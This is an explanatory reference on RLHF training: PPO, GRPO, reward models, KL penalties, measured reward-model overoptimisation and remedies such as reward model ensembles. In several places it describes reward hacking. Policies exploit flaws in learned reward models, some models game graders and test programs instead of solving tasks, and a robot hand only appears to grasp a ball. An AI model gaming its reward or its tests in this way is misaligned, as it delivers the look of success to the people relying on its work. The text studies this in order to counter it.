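# Reward model robustness, multiple objectives and process-based feedback in RLHF

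## How PPO-based RLHF works and where it fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) name RLHF as a key part of the training of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, all leading chatbot models that year.

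Pretraining, the long first phase on web text, teaches a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Following an instruction well is a different task, and nobody has a formula for how well a reply does it. But people can often tell a better reply from a worse one, and RLHF uses those judgments to train the model. Casper and colleagues trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose, and credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others with popularising today's version. Its early applications were simulated robots and Atari games.

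In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, token by token. Training changes those probabilities, so RLHF has to determine which answers should become more likely and by how much.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3, is the historical template for PPO-based RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps that later work still uses as its starting point.

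Training began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, from which the trained policy should not stray too far.

Imitation alone has limits because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. So in the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the model overfit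 in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together.

The model that learns from these pairs is the reward model. It is itself a language model, with the output layer that would predict the next token removed and a single number put out instead. To turn scores into predictions about people, most RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Then

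$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

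The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

A comparison also doesn't record how much better one answer is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to the evaluator. The evaluator recognises type B actions as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value and rates them at 0 in the other 60%. Type A wins most of the comparisons, although type B has the higher expected value.

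The labels are noisy, too. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, a reward model trained on four of the groups predicted those groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%. That is close to how well one contractor could predict another's choices, but the model is still wrong about more than a quarter of the comparisons, and the next step optimises the policy against it.

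### The reward and its penalty

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no further human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the answer more or less likely in future depending on the score.

If the score were the whole reward, the policy could drift far from the supervised model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty:

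$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is a coefficient that the developers choose. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the logarithm of the probability ratio is 5. The penalty is then 0.5 and the reward is 1.5. A log ratio of 5 is large, because it means the trained policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference policy to produce this answer. An answer with a lower score of 1.8 but a log ratio of 1 would receive a higher reward of 1.7.

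The deduction is called the KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, PPO implementations apply the penalty at each token but usually add the reward model's score only at the last token.

### PPO: advantage, value function and clipping

InstructGPT was trained on these rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. Such methods raise or lower the probability of each token in proportion to a number assigned to it. The raw reward is a poor choice for that number because it doesn't show whether an answer did better than expected. A reward of 1.5 is high for a prompt where the policy usually gets 1.0, but low for one where it usually gets 2.0. The algorithm instead needs the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected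 reward. Here the advantage is +0.5 for the first prompt and −0.5 for the second, so the same reward makes the answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

PPO estimates expected reward with a value function, another large model trained alongside the policy. At every token, the value function estimates how much reward is still to come. Comparing these estimates with what then happens gives each token its own advantage. PPO on a language model therefore involves four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value function as a copy of the reward model.

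The other distinctive part of PPO limits the size of each update. Generating answers is slow, so developers like to take several training steps on each batch of them; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on old data often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy uses the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With $A_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average over tokens of

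$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio within a band, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ a typical setting.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the answer, and its advantage is +0.5. After a step or two, its probability has risen to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. PPO takes the smaller of the two, 0.60. That value stays the same if the probability rises further, so its gradient is zero and this batch no longer reinforces the token.

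If the advantage is −0.5 instead and everything else stays the same, the two terms become −0.65 and −0.60. The minimum is −0.65, the unclipped term, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the probability back down. PPO takes the minimum so that clipping removes the incentive to go further in a direction that has already improved the objective, but still lets the algorithm undo a move in the wrong direction.

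Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while penalties on the KL divergence between successive policies averaged 0.74 at best. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task. The networks were tiny by present standards and the tasks did not involve language, so this is evidence that clipping stabilises learning but only weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

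Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping compares it with its own state at the start of each batch, while the KL penalty compares it with a reference policy that normally stays fixed throughout training. Because clipping's comparison point resets with every batch, the policy can still move very far in small clipped steps, so clipping offers little protection against a faulty reward model.

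The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, the share of outputs containing invented information fell from 41% to 21%. However, scores on several public language benchmarks dropped, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

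### GRPO and the move to verifiable rewards

The value function is the most awkward part of PPO. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to estimate a value at every token from a score given only at the end of the response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on DeepSeek's language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to avoid using a value function.

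GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and lets the group supply the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right (reward 1) and the other three are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL term.

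GRPO drops PPO's value function and therefore its separate estimate for each token. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, as well as the KL penalty, which it moves from the reward to the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO, with 64 samples per question, raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The reward in that experiment still came from a learned reward model.

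GRPO's simplification has side effects. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives extra weight to groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9, but if half are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. He notes the drawback that this removes the extra weight on problems the policy rarely solves, which may be the ones most worth learning from. Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. As a result, long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones.

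GRPO and verifiable rewards are now used for much of the training that once relied on PPO and learned rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a program, such as one that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes this shift as removing the reward model from training, and estimates that removing the value function roughly halves the memory and computation required. The KL penalty is also used less. Lambert reports that many training programs for reasoning models turn it off entirely, which makes some sense when there is no learned reward model to protect.

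Learned rewards are still used, however, because most chatbot requests have no answer key. Lambert notes in the same book that reasoning models trained mainly on verifiable rewards still go through large amounts of RLHF. The recipes near the end of this reference combine learned and verifiable rewards.

### Three faults

Casper and colleagues list well over a dozen problems with RLHF, some that better engineering could fix and some that they consider fundamental. Most of the repairs described in the following sections address three of these problems.

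The reward model only approximates human judgement, and training pushes the policy to exploit the places where the two differ. According to Casper and colleagues, language models trained without a KL penalty often end up producing nonsense that scores well. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the book, Lambert describes milder symptoms, such as long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones. The score can keep rising while real quality falls, and the next section covers measurements of this pattern. Verifiable rewards reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, since Lambert also reports models that exploit graders and test programs instead of solving the task.

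The reward model gives each answer a single score, which combines goals that can conflict. When a user asks for something dangerous, the most helpful answer differs from the least harmful one, and the score doesn't show which goal an answer served. The choice of which goal to put first can be arbitrary. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, then asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The score also combines the preferences of different evaluators. The standard method treats disagreement among them as noise, so it favors the majority's preferences.

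When an answer receives only one score, the algorithm has to work out which parts of the answer deserve the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a forty-line solution goes wrong in line 12 and a second mistake happens to cancel the first. The final answer is correct, so basic GRPO reinforces all forty lines equally, including the mistakes. PPO's value function can in principle tell the lines apart, but it has to learn how from the same single score. Verifiable rewards do not help here. *DemoPSD* (2026), a paper on a self-training method, describes the reward's lack of guidance on which tokens contributed to success or failure as a fundamental limitation of the standard setup.

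### Where a repair can enter

The training loop has five places at which developers can intervene. Later sections refer to them by the names used here.

1. Preference data. Developers decide who compares the answers, what the evaluators see and which question they answer. Asking separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer produces two datasets where InstructGPT had one, and asking about each line of a solution produces labels for steps.

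2. Reward model training. The same comparisons can produce a better or worse judge, depending on the model's size, its loss function and whether developers train one model or several. Retraining during the run belongs here too. In one version of its method, *DeepSeekMath* kept updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, because a reward model fitted to an earlier policy may not be able to judge the current one.

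3. Combination of rewards. Between the scoring of an answer and the calculation of its advantage, something has to turn all the signals into one number. The KL penalty is already a case of this: 2.0 for quality, minus 0.5 for drift. Researchers call the general operation scalarisation, and its commonest form is a weighted sum. The weights may be fixed, or they may change during training.

4. Advantage calculation. This is where a reward becomes a push on particular tokens. GRPO is itself a change at this point. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which a model scores every step of a solution, and the advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so that a line is no longer answerable for the lines before it.

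5. Order of training stages. InstructGPT went from demonstrations to comparisons to reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two steps can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons of the newest policy's answers, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. The timing involves a trade-off, as Casper and colleagues describe: collect new labels too often and much of the information in the old ones goes to waste, too seldom and the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Developers who use both verifiable and learned rewards must also decide which comes first, or whether to run them together.

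## Overoptimisation measured with a simulated judge

When a policy exploits its reward model, researchers usually cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The idea comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, and training makes it the target. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which that score still rises while true quality falls.

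Finding out when this stage begins requires judging the policy's answers many times, and human labels on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a model in place of the human judge.

### The gold model and its proxies

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These smaller models, called proxies, do the job of the reward model in ordinary RLHF.

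The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised it against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model. In some runs they used PPO, mostly without the KL penalty. In others they used best-of-n, which involves no training. They sampled n answers from the policy and kept the one the proxy scored highest.

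One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked the correct one, "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a garbled sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge answer at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

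### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For best-of-n it follows from a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples amount to 5.9 nats and 60,000 samples to 10. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they worked with its square root, $d$. The gain in gold score over the initial policy then fits

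$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. Here α and β are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is how much the policy gains from early optimisation and β is how quickly the gain wears out.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $e$ times the peak distance.

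With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain under the reinforcement learning law peaks at 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.72$ (7.4 nats). It falls back to zero at $d = e^2 \approx 7.39$ (55 nats), and beyond that point the policy is worse than it was before training. If β were 0.4, the gain would peak at 1.79, at 20 nats. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gain starts to fall.

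Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where its prediction held. They chose the reinforcement learning form because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. That form can't be right near $d = 0$, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. β fell smoothly, and roughly linearly, with the logarithm of their parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, α barely changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a later and higher peak.

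Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy any faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

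PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the initial policy, while each PPO update builds on the last one. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, though it works reasonably well within one method.

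Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty, with policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore had no benefit over stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

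Stopping early only helps if the run would otherwise have gone past the peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language models that pick the better of two stories, and varied how strongly training kept the policy close to its reference model. Under the strongest constraint, the policy's Elo-style rating from a gold judge peaked at 357. Under the weakest, it reached 1,122, so the stronger constraints had mostly held back useful learning.

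Fresh labels are another way to delay the decline. Suppose developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is $k$ times the gain from a distance of $d/k$. This total is $\beta d \log k$ more than the gain from a single run. With the invented coefficients, two rounds over a total distance of 7.39 would gain 2.56, while one round would gain nothing. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and it must fail for very short rounds.

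### Why noise alone gives no falling curve

A natural first guess is that the proxy is just a noisy version of the truth. Let the proxy score be the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average true score is then

$$E[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

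If the two variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 means a true score of 2 on average, and a proxy score of 6 means 3, so half of the apparent improvement is luck. But the average true score still always rises with the proxy score, so this effect alone cannot explain why the gold curves fall.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

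*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of such a proxy, with three possible answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the reference policy's own answers, this proxy's scores correlate strongly with quality (0.88). The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. At λ = 0.05, most of the probability moves from B to A, and average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86. At λ = 0.005, the worst answer, C, gets 69% of the probability, and average quality drops to 0.55, even though there is no random noise.

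Checking the proxy against more human labels may not reveal the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that scores ordinary answers correctly but overrates a rare kind of bad answer. If the policy writes such an answer once in 1,000 times and the judge scores it 2 points too high, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. A sample of 100 labelled answers would contain no bad ones about 90% of the time. Yet strong enough optimisation makes the policy write mostly bad answers of this kind.

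### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy away from such answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it can do so depends on how fast the probability of a reward model error shrinks as the error gets larger. They call the tail of the errors heavy if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in 100 answers adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers adds the same reward and reduces the divergence to 0.0003 nats. The average reward can therefore be raised by any amount with almost no KL penalty, while the average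 true quality stays about the same because hardly any answers change.

This trick does not work with a light tail. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, adding 10 to the average reward in this way requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, however extreme the errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results in which optimisation stays useful if true quality has a heavier tail than the errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the errors grows relatively heavier.

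Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues show that obvious ways of relaxing it fail. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for answers of middling quality. Nearly all very high scores then go to middling answers, so selecting harder on the score keeps picking them over better ones.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. A search for token sequences with extremely high scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

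If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold curves fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad, like answer C in the table. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The first explanation seems more likely because it fits the overlong answers that Gao and colleagues describe.

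Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a proxy's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. This preserves the order of the answers, so best-of-n would still pick the same answer, but the largest scores now dominate training. Under GRPO with a KL penalty, the score from a larger reward model rose and then collapsed.

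Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, a family of measures that penalise a policy more heavily for making a few rare answers many times more likely. With these, the larger model's score rose and levelled off. They present the experiment as a stress test, because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

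Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published one in September 2026. In their model the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. Any given answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, which stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The average gain over the base policy then cannot exceed

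$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Both halves of the bound use the fact that the best of $n$ normal draws is, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ lets the policy choose among roughly $e^K$ draws. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about any others. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$ therefore limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves the bound up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

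Since $\sqrt{K}$ is $d$, the first half is linear in $d$, like the first term of the older best-of-n law. The second half is a limit set by the data. Optimising beyond the point where the two meet cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting the proxy. The table shows where they meet when $p = 1$, meaning that every comparison is relevant to every prompt.

| Comparisons | KL budget at which data becomes the limit | Largest possible gain | Increase over the row above |
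|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17σ | – |
| 30,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.69σ | 12% |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.16σ | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 nats | 5.59σ | 8% |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the maximum score from the simulated judge by about 8%, and only if developers also let the policy reach a higher KL divergence from the initial policy. That is a poor return on ten times as many labels if every label costs money.

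Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama, and proxies from the Qwen3 family with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

With the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The returns to data therefore diminish fast, but the exact form is less certain because $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results for the two larger proxies favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ when the labels are free of noise. With about a third of the labels flipped at random, the fits explained only around 95% of the variation,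 and $\log M$ did marginally better for the smallest proxy.

The fits also do not test the constants in the bound, because each curve had a free intercept and slope. Best-of-8,192 amounts to 8 nats, well below the 13.3 in the table for the full dataset. Data could have been the limit throughout only if $p$ were about 0.005 or less, and at that value ten times as much data adds about 13%.

Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies either. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of fixed samples that imitates KL-penalised training. The true rewards were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

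The model resembles one by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. They also prove that, under certain conditions, limited optimisation of even a crude proxy improves on the starting point.

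### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some popular methods train no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaled. Solving for $r$ gives λ times the log ratio of this policy to the reference, plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

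In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates again rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

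The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the good fit is weak evidence for the precise shape of the curve. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, and the largest was more resistant. Policy size had a weak effect under PPO, but in DPO the policy is also the reward model, and larger reward models are harder to exploit.

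Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the comparisons constrain the policy. If there are three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that puts almost all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so probability can shift to a great many unlabelled ones.

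### What a simulated judge cannot show about people

In all of these experiments, the gold score counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because they can measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Human evaluators sometimes pick an answer that only looks right. In one early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

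The sponge riddle shows that the gold model is not fully reliable. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one that called a pothole a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge answer, so the measurements count it as an improvement.

It is unclear whether such errors make overoptimisation look milder or worse than it is. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies on the same GPT-3 architecture, and any faults the models share would make it look milder. But strong optimisation moves the policy away from the gold model's training data as well as the proxy's, so some of the measured decline could come from errors in the gold model's scores. A gold model from another family, such as the one Aouad and colleagues used, makes shared faults less likely, but it is still a reward model and can be wrong.

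The simulated labels also differ from human ones. The judge used by Gao and colleagues never contradicted itself, whereas human evaluators often disagree. Aouad and colleagues added random noise, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and a policy can learn to exploit that. Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies that also found overoptimisation, so it is not an artefact of simulation. It is still unknown whether the fitted curves and their peaks apply to human judgements.

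The story-writing experiment shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of gold judge. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes 79% of the time on stories written by people. They then compared proxies that reason before giving a verdict with proxies that give only the verdict. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the policies trained on them peaked at lower gold scores in seven of eight comparisons.

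In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories at the checkpoint the gold judge rated highest began with the same line, so readers might rate them lower than the judge did. Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose those from the verdict-only proxies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

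## Ensembles of reward models inside PPO

A policy that exploits its reward model depends on that model's particular mistakes. A second reward model, trained separately, may not make the same mistakes, so an answer that only one of them rates highly is suspect. Developers apply this idea in an ensemble by training several reward models instead of one and using a rule to combine their scores into a single reward before PPO calculates the advantage.

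*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of this remedy on language models, using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues.

### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose $k$ reward models give an answer the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{low}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

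The second rule is worst-case scoring. The third subtracts an uncertainty penalty equal to the variance of the scores times a coefficient λ (λ here is unrelated to the KL penalty). In the following invented example, the first reward model has a flaw that one answer exploits.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 1.0 | 1.42 |
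| Sound | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.97 | 2.8 | 2.96 |

The exploitative answer ranks higher under the mean, because one very high score makes up for a low one, but lower under the other two rules. Its scores have a variance of 4.17, compared with 0.02 for the sound answer, so at λ = 0.5 the variance penalty lowers its score by 2.08 points. At λ = 0.1 the penalty would be only 0.42 points and the exploitative answer would still rank higher. The ranking changes at a λ of about 0.13. A suitable λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

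Worst-case scoring has no coefficient to tune, but the members' scores have to be comparable. Training determines only the differences between a model's scores, so one member could score everything ten points lower than the rest. Its score would always be the lowest, so the others would have no influence. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

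*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats all three rules as cases of one formula, derived by replacing the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. One of its derivations uses robust optimisation, for which the standard formula is

$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big)$$

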